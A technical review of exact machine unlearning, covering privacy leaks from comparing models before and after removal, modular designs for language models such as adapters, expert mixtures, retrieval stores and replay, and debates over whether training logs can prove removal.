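If people fix their deletion requests in advance, SISA with independent assignment achieves α = β = γ = 0. In the lookup-table example, no value of α is large enough for the guarantee to hold if β and γ are below 1/4.

The repair is also hard to use because a small β requires a large ε²k, which makes α large too. If we ignore the constants and the terms with δ, reducing β to 0.01 requires an ε²k of about 9.2, which makes e^α about 10,000. A guarantee that lets probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000 is very weak. Gupta and colleagues say that the constants rule out useful parameters in most realistic settings.

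Each answer also uses up some of the privacy allowance. If each answer is ε′-differentially private, the operator can give about ε²/(8ε′² ln(1/δ)) answers before having to retrain everything with new random choices. With ε = 0.5, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.000001, that is about 22 answers.

Smaller amounts of noise worked better in experiments than the theory would suggest. Gupta and colleagues added noise to the gradients during training until they could no longer distinguish the result from full retraining. The noise reduced accuracy after the removals from 50.7% to 45.5% on CIFAR-10 with six shards, and from 97.3% to 91.3% on MNIST. But their test shows only that one way of choosing removal requests had stopped working, and someone might find a better one.

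Some methods don't need the repair. Cao and Yang's sums involve no randomness, so a requester has no random choices to learn about. Methods that draw all their randomness after the request arrives are also safe, as is full retraining with new random choices. For other methods, many researchers still assume that the problem doesn't arise. Cianfarani and Cohen observe that non-adaptive definitions remain popular, and *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) assumes that requests are independent of the released models.

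Even full retraining can't erase what the choice of deletion requests reveals. Chourasia and Shah raised this concern in 2023, and *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a public message board. Someone removes Alice's message, then removes Bob's if Alice had mentioned him, or Charlie's if she hadn't. Anyone who knows this rule can tell whether Alice's deleted message mentioned Bob by checking whose messages remain.

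### Removal does not keep the data secret

Exact removal determines what the new model depends on, but it doesn't stop someone who kept the old model or its answers from comparing them with the new model. In the earlier example with six numbers, removing the 8 changed the pooled mean from 7 to 6.8. Anyone who knows both means and that the count went from six to five can calculate the two totals, 42 and 34, and subtract to get the removed number, even though the removal was exact.

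In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether this also happens with trained classifiers. They trained models on 5,000 records and retrained each from scratch without one of the records. They trained a second classifier to judge, from the confidence scores of both versions, whether a record was the removed one or had never been in the data. For comparison, they ran an ordinary membership inference test on the old model alone. The results below are the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

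| Data and model | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income data), decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Insta-NY (tabular data), logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet network | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| MNIST, small neural network | 0.496 | 0.511 |

For the decision tree and the logistic regression, the old model alone revealed practically nothing about who was in its data, but the removal request exposed the person. On MNIST, removing one digit changed the small network so little that comparing the old and new models hardly helped to expose it.

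The effect was weaker when several records were removed together. With logistic regression on Insta-NY, the score fell from 0.972 for one record to 0.842 for a group of ten. It also fell for a SISA system with five shards, probably because averaging the components dilutes the influence of any one record. Processing requests in batches therefore gives some privacy as well as saving computation.

Chen and colleagues tried four defences. Publishing only the highest confidence scores did almost nothing. Publishing only the predicted label lowered the score to about 0.5, though they warn that other researchers have recovered much of the confidence information from labels. Temperature scaling, which makes a model's confidence scores less extreme, lowered the score from about 0.97 to between 0.61 and 0.65. Training both versions with differential privacy, this time applied to the records, lowered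 it to roughly 0.5 but can make the model less accurate.

Comparing a language model before and after removal can reveal the removed text itself. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B, on news articles, invented author biographies and biology papers. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained models again without 10% of the data, so the removal was exact for the fine-tuning data. They assumed that an attacker knew the start of a removed passage, or the question in a question-and-answer pair, and could see the probabilities that both versions gave to each next word. They measured how often the attacker could recover the rest word for word.

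| Removed text and model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News, Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Simulated patient records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The new models almost never reproduced the removed text on their own, as expected after exact removal. The old models already leaked a good deal, and comparing the two versions leaked more. The increase was smaller when the old model had memorised more, because there was less left to extract.

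Wu and colleagues tried two defences, and neither was satisfactory. Adding unrelated text to the second round of fine-tuning, up to ten times as much as they had removed, reduced recovery only slightly. Adding noise during training could reduce recovery to about the level achieved with the old model alone, but the new model then performed barely better than the pretrained model on the retained data.

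All these comparisons need the old model or a record of its outputs. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch off the old version, and *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* assumes that it does. Switching it off won't help if someone has already saved the outputs. A company that has published its weights can't take them back, so a person who asks for her data to be removed from such a model may draw attention to it.

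Removing one person's data can also expose people who never asked for removal. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a system publishes 6 as the median of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If the person with the 10 leaves and the system reports the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 4, which is another person's record. They also prove that, for a certain counting task, an operator can publish one answer that protects everyone's privacy. But if the operator retrains perfectly after each removal, an attacker who controls a small number of records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by removing them one at a time. Any definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies, including the exact standard, therefore permits this attack.

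### What the retained records still contain

Information can remain in the training data after its record is removed, because other records repeat it. Liu notes that the *New York Times* could list its own articles in a removal request but not every quotation or adaptation of them. A person might have her blog post removed while a local newspaper's summary of it stays in the training data. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction*, say that a language model may still reveal confidential information after exact unlearning if it can infer that information from other records. They say this makes it hard for users to trust that the removal worked.

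This fits the definition of exactness, because the reference retraining also uses the newspaper's summary. A removal that also erased what the model learned from the summary would not be exact.

Whether a surviving text counts as a mistake depends on what the request covered. If it covered every copy of the blog post, an operator who misses a word-for-word copy on another website has not fully carried out the request. The newspaper's summary is part of the retained data unless the request covered it too. The blogger could ask for summaries to be removed as well, but someone would then have to find them all and decide how close a text must be to the post to count. The proof can't show whether they found every summary or how close is close enough.

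Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues try to meet the user's wish differently, using a second language model to check each answer for the unwanted information and send it back for revision if necessary. This can block a fact whichever record it came from, but it only suppresses the fact and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

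## Can large language models be built so that removal is exact?

Sharding works poorly for large language models because they benefit from training on all their text together. If a developer splits the text into ten shards, each model trains on only a tenth of it, and the operator has to store ten full-sized models and run them all on every question. Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, measured the computation needed to answer questions with LLaMA, a language model from Meta. On a set of questions about sport, one fine-tuned model needed about 7 billion arithmetic operations per question, and an ensemble of four needed about 28 billion.

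Retraining even one component takes a lot of computing. In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), training a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, took three days on 512 high-end chips. If ten such models each had a tenth of the data, retraining one would take the same 512 chips about seven hours. Smaller shards would reduce the computing needed for removal, and at the extreme a developer could give every source its own module. But the number of weights would then grow in proportion to the number of sources, which can be in the millions, as *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) points out.

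Most exact methods for language models keep one shared base model and isolate only the data that the developer adds later, so their guarantees cover only that later data. Replaying a logged training run could in principle cover all the training data, but it may require repeating almost the whole run.

### Adapters that the operator can switch off

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the pretrained weights unchanged. In LoRA, a common type, the developer adds a correction XᵀY to a layer's d × d weight matrix, where X and Y each have only r rows and d columns. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

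Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, use adapters in a method called S3T, short for sequence-aware sharded sliced training. The developer divides the fine-tuning data into shards and slices, as in SISA, but trains a different adapter at each stage:

1. The developer trains the adapter in the model's last layer on slice 1, with all the other adapters switched off.
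2. The developer freezes that adapter and trains the one in the second-last layer on slices 1 and 2.
3. The developer continues backwards through the layers in this way until the final adapter has used every slice. (Each stage can also cover several layers.)

The adapter from stage 3 therefore depends only on slices 1 to 3. If there are five slices and someone asks the operator to remove a record in slice 3, the operator sets the adapters from stages 3, 4 and 5 to zero. The first two adapters stay on because the developer finished training them before using the record. The operator doesn't retrain anything and needs only one saved model, while SISA needs a checkpoint for every slice.

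#### Slice orders in reserve

A request that falls in slice 1 disables every adapter. To guard against this, the developer trains several copies of each component before release, each with the slices in a different order. With four slices, the developer could use the four rotations:

| Order of slices | Usable after a request in slice 1 | Usable after another in slice 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | none |
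| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | none |

After each request, the operator switches to the copy with the most usable slices. If two requests fall at random in this shard, the chance of keeping at least two slices is 25% with a single order and 75% with the four rotations. But if the requests fall in slices 1 and 3, every rotation keeps at most one slice, while the order 2, 4, 1, 3 would have kept two.

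The reserve copies also let the system handle more requests before it has to start again. Suppose the operator never retrains a component and just falls back on whatever still works. With a single order, the system fails once requests have hit the first slice of every shard. For m shards of L slices, this takes on average

mL(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

requests. With five shards of four slices, that is about 46. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ran SISA this way on small pictures, it ran out of working models after about 40. With all four rotations, every slice comes first in some copy, so requests must hit all 20 slices, which takes about 72 on average. They also prove that having more orders than slices doesn't raise this number, although it can leave the operator with a better model in the meantime.

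If the developer knows which people are likely to ask for removal, a second algorithm chooses slice orders that put those people's data late but still differ from one another.

#### What S3T costs, and what it guarantees

S3T's staged training hardly reduced accuracy before any data was removed. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on Alpaca, a set of example instructions and answers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama2-13B scored 51.6% with S3T and 51.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. The largest loss was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where Llama2-7B scored 43.0% instead of 46.3%. In a separate test on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, S3T handled 1,000 removal requests 2.8 times faster than SISA and 25 times faster than retraining after every request.

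Much of the computation happens before release, because four slice orders require four times as many training runs as one. The storage saving also shrinks as orders are added, and with as many orders as slices, the operator stores as many models as SISA stores checkpoints. Accuracy falls as deletion requests arrive, because switching off the adapters from stages 3, 4 and 5 also discards what they learned from retained records.

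That loss limits the sense in which S3T is exact. A reference retraining run would use all the retained records, but S3T stops using many of them until the next full retraining. The removed record has no influence on the adapters still in use, so S3T is causally exact, as S K and colleagues use the term. But the model's distribution matches only that of a reference run restricted to the surviving slices.

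The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that nobody will ask to remove pretraining data, and Llama's original weights stay in place no matter what the operator switches off.

### Experts that the operator can leave out

FlexOlmo isolates larger bodies of text, such as a publisher's archive. It is a mixture-of-experts model: each layer has several parallel networks, called experts, and a small router that selects which experts process each token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually train the experts and the router together on all the data, but Shi and colleagues let each data owner train one expert separately.

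The developer first trains a public model on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner takes a copy, adds a new expert beside the public one, and trains the new expert on 50 billion tokens of the owner's data. The owner also trains one row of the router, which determines when the model uses that expert. Everything from the public model stays frozen. Because all the experts are trained alongside the same frozen model, the developer can combine them without further training.

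To remove an owner's data, the operator deletes that owner's expert and router row. The other experts never used the data, so the remaining model is what the same procedure would have produced if the owner had never taken part. Removing a single document is harder, because either the owner has to retrain the expert without it or the operator has to leave out the whole expert.

An optional last step weakens this isolation. A classifier trained on each owner's documents picks out similar public documents, and the developer uses these to tune all the router's rows together. Every row then depends slightly on every owner's data. After an owner leaves, exact removal requires tuning the router again without the documents picked for that owner. A developer could also skip this step and accept a slightly lower average score, which with seven owners' experts was 51.3 without tuning and 52.4 with it.

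The table compares average scores on 24 tasks for a smaller version with three owners, whose data covered mathematics, code and educational text.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Separate models whose predictions the system averages | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 |

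The separate models most closely resemble SISA, although they too started from the public model. FlexOlmo beat them by 4.4 points and came within 3.7 points of joint training on all the data. However, the full FlexOlmo model has 37 billion weights, compared with 7 billion for the public model, and uses 20 billion of them for each token.

When Shi and colleagues left out the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. A data owner who withdraws might still see some of her text in the model's answers. For example, the public model had never seen the mathematics collection, yet it completed 0.1% of the documents tested almost word for word, apparently because their openings had predictable continuations.

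The guarantee of exact removal covers the owners' collections but not the trillion tokens used to train the public model. Which text it covers depends on how the developer sorted the data. For example, a classifier separated the news collection from the rest of a web crawl, so any article it missed remained in the public model's training data.

#### Why later training makes isolation harder

FlexOlmo's recipe works less well when developers train a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that freezing the shared layers during this training made experts much worse. They think this is because the training has to change the model's general behaviour, including how it uses its attention layers, not just add knowledge.

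The BAR method trains each expert separately but gradually unfreezes the shared layers. By the reinforcement learning stage, which rewards correct answers, all of the shared layers can change. BAR then averages the experts' versions of these layers and trains the router on a 5% sample of the instruction data from every subject. The combined model scored 49.1 on average, compared with 50.5 for a single model retrained on everything.

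Deleting an expert from BAR would not be exact removal, because the data used to train that expert also affected the averaged layers and the router. But an operator who had kept the separate versions of those layers could average them again without the removed one and retrain the router on the other subjects' data. This would restore the isolation between whole subjects while repeating only a small part of the training. Morrison and colleagues did not design BAR for removal and do not test this.

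### Keeping the data outside the weights

A developer can also adapt a language model through in-context learning, which means putting worked examples in the prompt. This doesn't change the weights, so they contain nothing from the examples. But deleting an example from the prompt doesn't always make the removal exact, because the choice of examples may depend on others that the developer considered but didn't use.

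Removal is easy if the program chooses the prompt's examples at random. If a removed example is in the prompt, the program draws a replacement from the rest, and otherwise nothing needs to change. More accurate methods sort all the examples into clusters and use the example closest to each cluster's centre. Removing any example can then move a centre and change the selection, so the operator has to repeat the clustering.

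Muresanu and colleagues reduce this computation by rounding the centres to a grid with a random offset. In a large collection, removing one example rarely moves a centre far enough to change its rounded position. The chance of having to repeat the clustering is inversely proportional to the number of examples, and the computation needed to repeat it is proportional to that number, so the expected computation doesn't depend on the size of the collection.

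On 15 difficult language tasks, their method matched sharded fine-tuning on several, but its relative performance varied widely between tasks and they could not explain why. The longer prompt also adds computation to every answer. On the questions about sport, removal from an ordinary fine-tuned model took about 71 trillion operations, while removal from the prompt took almost none. But two examples in the prompt added 13.7 billion operations per question, which cancels the saving after about 5,200 questions. A service that answers more questions than that between removal requests would use less computation by fine-tuning normally and retraining each time. With four examples, the limit falls to about 2,600, slightly lower than for an ensemble of four shards.

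The guarantee again covers only the data used for adaptation, a limit included in the title of the published version, *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues, 2025).

#### Documents in a retrieval store

A searchable store can hold millions of documents, whereas a prompt has room for only a few examples. *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 1.3 billion weights trained on public-domain or permissively licensed text. While running, each model searches a separate store of riskier text, such as copyrighted books and news. The paper's better method finds passages in the store that resemble the text so far and adjusts the model's prediction using the words that came next in those passages.

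The operator removes a book by deleting its entries from the store. Each document contributes only its own entries, so the remaining store is the same as one built without the book. Across 14 kinds of text, adding the store closed 90% of the gap in text prediction between the permissive model and Pythia, a similar-sized model trained mostly on riskier data.

Deleting the entries may not remove every copy in a working product. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, warn that information can also remain in search indexes, caches and the long-term memories of AI agents. For instance, an agent may have summarised the book in its notes. Exact removal from the whole product would also have to delete everything made from the book.

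Deleting text from the store would also leave the trained weights unchanged. Min and colleagues trained their model on text that included US court decisions, and they did not filter out personal information. A person named in one of those decisions could not remove her details from the model by asking for a deletion from the store.

### Modular pretraining in 2026

Two methods from 2026 are designed to make pretraining data removable, but removal is not exact in either, because both let the model learn from all its data together.

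*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method for giving different users access to different abilities of one model. For example, only approved biologists might have access to its knowledge of viruses. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to a large shared core. Training on a text about viruses always updates the virus module and also updates the core with a set probability, 50% in the main experiment. Switching off the module therefore leaves some of the influence of these texts in the core.

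Setting this probability to zero would not be enough to make removal exact. During training on general text, the program sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it. The core's updates then depend on what that module learned from its own data. A developer would have to turn off both features to isolate the core completely, and the parts would then work together somewhat less well.

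GRAM approximated exact removal well. Using a collection of children's stories, Roland and colleagues compared it with filtered models, which were trained without particular story topics. They measured the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same prediction error. For one removed topic, the share was 61% for GRAM and 65% for a filtered model that had never seen the topic. For the topics they kept, GRAM averaged 95% and the filtered models 96%. GRAM stayed close to the filtered models at sizes up to 5 billion weights.

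Ghosal and colleagues work with much smaller units. They trained a billion-weight model on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a separate source. In each layer, 500 "backbone" neurons are active for every article. A random number generator seeded with the article's title picks another 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. Details found in only one article tend to settle in its own 100 neurons, because training on other articles changes those neurons less often. Once they predict the detail well, little error is left to change the backbone.

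After an article's neurons were switched off, the model lost facts found only in that article but kept facts found elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article. Its general language scores were about the same as an ordinary model's. However, every article updates the backbone, so the design does not rule out leftover influence. The model also differed slightly more from a retrained one when articles shared more neurons.

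Such removals are also hard to make permanent. If the operator only stops using an article's neurons, the information in them stays in the model's file. Setting the neurons to zero erases it, but about 75,000 articles share each neuron in the pool. Removing 80 articles this way would erase about 63% of the pool.

### Replaying the training run

Deterministic replay needs no isolated parts. The developer trains one ordinary model on all the data but records the run in enough detail to repeat it exactly. Abdullah X built and tested such a system:

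1. Before training, the program writes a plan for every small batch: which records it contains and in what order, the random seed, the step size, and the update of the weights to which it contributes. A log records the same details as training proceeds.
2. The program regularly saves checkpoints. These contain the weights and the state of the optimizer, which is the part of the program that keeps running averages of past gradients.
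3. When a removal request arrives, the operator makes a new copy of the training data without the removed records. The program finds the first update that used any of them and loads the latest checkpoint from before that update.
4. The program follows the rest of the plan. Wherever the plan calls for a removed record, the program inserts a dummy text and multiplies its contribution by zero.

As with SISA's checkpoints, the replay starts from a state that the removed records had not influenced, then uses only the retained records. If the program is deterministic, repeating the run gives the same final state, bit for bit.

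The program sums the errors in a batch instead of averaging them, because removing a record from an average would rescale the contributions of the others. It also skips an update if every record that contributes to it has been removed, because the optimizer's running averages could otherwise still change the weights.

#### Which run is the reference?

A small example shows how the treatment of a removed slot changes the final weights. Consider a model with one weight that starts at 0, and the records 4, 8, 2 and 6 in batches of two. For each batch, the program adds up the differences between the records and the weight, then moves the weight by a quarter of the total. The first batch takes the weight to 3 and the second to 3.5. There are at least three ways to train without the 8:

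| Treatment of the gap | Batches | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the slot empty and add up the differences | (4, –), (2, 6) | 2.5 |
| Drop the record and move by half the average difference | (4), (2, 6) | 3 |
| Move later records forward and add up the differences | (4, 2), (6) | 2.625 |

For full batches, half the average difference equals a quarter of the total, so the first two rows differ only when a record is missing. In the last row, the 2 affects the weight one step earlier than before. In a real run, repacking can also change the number of updates.

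None of these results is wrong, so anyone claiming a bit-for-bit match has to specify the reference run. Abdullah X's reference run keeps the slots and gives them zero weight. Anyone who wants the model that a fresh run on repacked data would produce needs a different reference.

#### What the experiments showed

For each test, Abdullah X ran the reference separately, using the original data with the removed slots set to zero, and compared it with a replay from data that no longer contained the records. On Pythia 2.8B, with a random 5% of 20,256 records removed, the two runs matched exactly on all 2,775,208,960 numbers in the model. On Llama 3.2 1B, with 400 of 4,000 question-and-answer examples about invented authors removed, they matched exactly on all 1,498,482,688 numbers. The optimizer states matched too, so further training would start from the same point.

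The reference and the replay shared most of their code, so the comparison could miss a bug that affected both. The comparison does show that the replay could reach the specified result without access to the removed text.

The log takes little space. For Pythia 2.8B, the log and the list of record identifiers came to 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. The operator has to protect the list, because it still includes the identifiers of removed records. If an identifier contains someone's name, keeping it could defeat the purpose of a removal request.

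#### Why replay is expensive

The operator must restart before the earliest removed record, so the cost depends on where that record was. Suppose a run uses T records once each, and the m removed ones are at random positions. They divide the other T − m records into m + 1 gaps, counting those before the first removed record and after the last. By symmetry, every gap has the same expected length, (T − m)/(m + 1). The first removed record comes just after the first gap, so its expected position is

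(T − m)/(m + 1) + 1 = (T + 1)/(m + 1)

If there is a checkpoint immediately before that position K, the operator must repeat T − K + 1 of the T positions. The expected share of the run to repeat is therefore

(T + 1)m / (T(m + 1)) ≈ m/(m + 1)

| Removed positions | Expected share of the run to repeat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 95.2% |
| 203 | 99.5% |
| 1,013 | 99.9% |

In practice, checkpoints are further apart, which can only increase the amount of retraining. Training on the same data several times also increases it, because every record first appears during the first pass. With five passes, removing one random record means repeating about 90% of the run on average.

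Replaying the Pythia 2.8B run after the 5% removal took 3,136 seconds, nearly as long as the original run's 3,183. The replay is shorter when all the removed records come late in the run. In a test of this on the smaller Pythia 160M, 40.8% of the updates had to be repeated. A developer who could predict which records people will want removed could place them near the end, but one unexpected request to remove an early record would still force a long replay.

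Abdullah X started from models that other organisations had already pretrained, so the results cover only the data added after that. A developer who kept the log and checkpoints from the first step of pretraining could in principle extend the guarantee to all the data, without the loss of accuracy that comes from splitting it. The whole run would have to be reproducible across all the chips involved, which Abdullah X did not test, since each run used a single graphics chip. The method can't be used on an existing model whose developer didn't keep these records.

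## Why can the finished weights not show what a model was trained on?

Suppose a model stores only the mean of its training data. It stores 2 whether the data are 1, 2 and 3 or just 1 and 3. If someone asks the operator to remove the record 2, retraining without it produces the same model as doing nothing, so nobody can tell from the stored number whether the operator retrained.

The stored mean can rule out some training sets. If it were 2.4, the operator could not have trained on only 1 and 3. But a mean of 2 doesn't confirm that the operator trained on only those numbers, because 0 and 4 also have that mean, as do many other sets of numbers.

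### Different data can give the same weights

The same thing happens with a model that fits a straight line. The points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) all lie on the line y = 2x, so the best-fitting line is the same with or without the middle point. Once the model fits that line, its error on each point is zero, so training on them further would not change the weights.

Neural networks rarely fit their data so neatly, but they usually learn from the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have the same average. Take a line y = wx + c whose weights, w and c, both start at 0. If the error is half the squared difference, a point (x, y) has a gradient of −xy for w and −y for c. A batch of (1, 6) and (3, 2) therefore has an average gradient of −6 for w and −4 for c. A batch of (0, 2) and (2, 6) has the same averages, although the two batches share no points. One training step on either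 batch would move the line to the same place.

The gradients match only at the starting weights. After one step of size 0.1, the average gradient for w would be −2.2 for the batch (1, 6) and (3, 2) but −4.4 for the batch (0, 2) and (2, 6). Two batches that produce the same update at one point in training may therefore produce clearly different gradients at the next.

Counting shows that larger models must have the same ambiguity. LeNet-5, a small image classifier often used in tests, has 61,706 weights, which take up about 2 million bits. The 60,000 training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, take up about 376 million bits. There are far more possible training sets of that size than possible settings of the weights, so many training sets must produce the same model, even when all the random choices in training are fixed. But nearly all of those sets would be noise, so counting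 doesn't show that any particular model could have come from a different, believable training set.

Weights can still carry a lot of information about single records. In an example from *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025), a model's only weight settles near −2 after training on 20 records. If only the first record changes, from −0.5 to 0.2, the weight settles near 2. *Quantifying Information Disclosure During Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025) presents a score for how much training discloses about each record, which helps predict how well various privacy attacks on a model will work.

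This kind of evidence is better for showing that a record was in the training data than that it wasn't. A model that completes a long and unusual passage word for word very probably learned from a copy of it, but a model may also learn from a passage without memorising it, and so be unable to complete it.

### What a training log adds

Since the final weights don't show what a model was trained on, an outsider might ask to see how the operator arrived at them. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a training log could prove removal. The log contains the weights before each step, the batch of data used, and settings such as the step size. An auditor can load the weights from one step, repeat the update with the listed batch, and compare the result with the next weights in the log.

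Write g(w, x) for the weights that result from one update, starting from weights w and using batch x. A log (w₀, x₀), (w₁, x₁), … is **valid** with tolerance ε if, at every step i,

distance(wᵢ₊₁, g(wᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

The distance is usually the straight-line distance, with each weight as one coordinate. Auditors need a tolerance because computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which the hardware adds numbers can change the sum. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* points out that two models trained on different types of graphics chip can end up with different weights, even with the same random seed and data order.

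The table shows three logs for a model with one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the mean of each batch. All three logs contain the same weights.

| Log | First batch | Weight after it | Second batch | Weight after it | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 8 | 3 | 2, 6 | 3.5 | 0 |
| B | 5, 7 | 3 | 2, 6 | 3.5 | 0 |
| C | 5, 7.1 | 3 | 2, 6 | 3.5 | 0.025 |

Logs A and B are valid even with zero tolerance, so an auditor can't tell from them whether the operator trained on the 8. In log C, repeating the first step gives 3.025 instead of 3. An auditor would accept this log with a tolerance of 0.03 but reject it with a tolerance of 0.01.

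Thudi and colleagues call this kind of substitution **forging**. A dataset D′ forges D if, for every exact log of training on D, there is another log that has the same weights at every step, uses only batches from D′, and is valid within the tolerance. If this D′ is D without the removed record, the unchanged model has one valid log that includes the record and another that doesn't. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic scheme meant to resist forging. It distinguishes exact forgery, which has zero error, from approximate forgery, which has a small positive error.

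Thudi and colleagues prove that, with zero tolerance, two datasets forge each other if and only if training on them can produce exactly the same sequences of weights. With a positive tolerance ε, if D′ can stand in for D within ε, and D″ can stand in for D′ within ε, D″ may still differ from D by more than ε.

### Why larger batches are easier to match

The main theorem uses the fact that averages of large samples vary little. Suppose that the records are independent draws from one source, such as the same population of photographs. Let μ be the average update that a record produces at some given weights, and let σ² be the variance of that update, summed over all the weights. The update from a batch of b records also has mean μ, but its variance is only σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, a standard limit on how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, the probability that a batch's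 update is at least ε away from μ is at most

q = σ²/(bε²)

Two independent batches are therefore both within ε of μ with a probability of at least (1 − q)², and in that case their updates are within 2ε of each other. To cover complete logs, let n be the number of batches in D′, m the greatest number of steps in a log, and α the number of possible logs of training on D. Using the largest σ² at any weights in those logs, Thudi and colleagues calculate that D′ forges D within 2ε with a probability of at least

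((1 − q)(1 − qⁿ))^(mα)

If the batches become larger while n, m and α stay the same, q approaches 0 and this probability approaches 1.

The required batches can be very large. Suppose σ is 0.01 and ε is 0.001, so q = 100/b. With 10,000 records in each batch, two batches give updates within 0.002 of each other at least 98% of the time. If ε were one millionth, each batch would need 10 billion records for the same 98% guarantee. Chebyshev's inequality is conservative, so close matches may be common in much smaller batches, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

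Thudi and colleagues then suppose that the operator can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new records from a source that never repeats one. They conclude that, for any positive tolerance, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that the operator can forge using a completely separate dataset. They infer that removal is not well defined for models trained on batches in the usual way if it is defined only in terms of the weights or the log.

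This shows that some datasets have substitutes, so a definition that must work for every dataset fails. An operator's particular dataset may still not have one. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that they prove such examples exist without showing what they look like.

### What this means for exact unlearning

This argument was first made against approximate unlearning. If a method counts as successful when its weights are close to weights that training without the record could produce, the original model sometimes already qualifies, and the operator can claim success without changing anything.

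Exact unlearning has the same problem when an outsider sees only the weights or a bare log. Suppose the operator of a SISA system says it retrained component 7 without a certain record. An outsider can't confirm this from the component's weights. A valid log that omits the record doesn't prove it either if the same weights also have a valid log that includes it.

Part of the difficulty, according to Thudi and colleagues, is that researchers originally designed training logs to settle disputes over who had trained a model. A thief who has copied the final weights doesn't have the intermediate ones, and it is hard to invent a believable training history from nothing. But an operator who claims to have removed a record already has the complete history of the original run.

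The usual definition of exact unlearning compares probability distributions, but one finished model is a single draw from a distribution. Suppose a final weight is always either 2 or 3, and it is 2 in 60% of runs that train with a record and in 40% of runs that train without it. Someone who sees a weight of 2 learns very little about whether the operator used the record. To check the definition, they would need to know which procedure produced the weight.

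Thudi and colleagues show that an operator who is free to choose how the program draws its batches can make the distributions match, so comparing whole distributions doesn't solve the problem in that case. Reference retraining removes this freedom by fixing the algorithm, including how it draws batches. But an outsider then needs evidence that the operator followed that algorithm.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that removal is well defined only for the algorithm, and that the only claim an operator can have audited is that it used a particular algorithm outsiders can inspect. They see promise in verifiable computation, which gives outsiders evidence of what a computer calculated. Their conclusion supports the case for proof by construction, which is already about the procedure.

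#### The first measurements

Thudi and colleagues tested how closely substitute batches could reproduce logged weights, using LeNet-5 trained on MNIST. They took training steps that had used a certain record, replaced each batch with one that lacked the record, and measured how far the resulting weights were from the logged ones. With batches of 1,000, the error was around 0.000001 in 100 trials. Smaller batches gave much larger errors, consistent with the theorem. When the substitutes came from a pool of only 1,000 records, a sixtieth of the data, the error was still below 0.0001.

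They described these as initial results and warned that such a log might not pass every checking scheme. Some later accounts have been less careful. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of methods for verifying unlearning, states that forged records with errors as low as one in a million easily pass verification, but whether they would pass depends on how much error the auditor tolerates.

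### Is an error of one in a million small?

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) gave the first major reply in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They found conditions that an auditor can check efficiently on the saved weights. If the conditions hold, no other set of training samples could have produced the same step. In their experiments, the conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including those that the earlier method had classed as forgeable.

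The disagreement came from the definitions. Thudi and colleagues allow a small error at each step, whereas Baluta and colleagues require algebraic equality, arguing that small errors grow during training and lead to noticeably different final models. In a talk about the research, Baluta presented the test as a way for courts to resolve artists' claims that companies had trained on their work.

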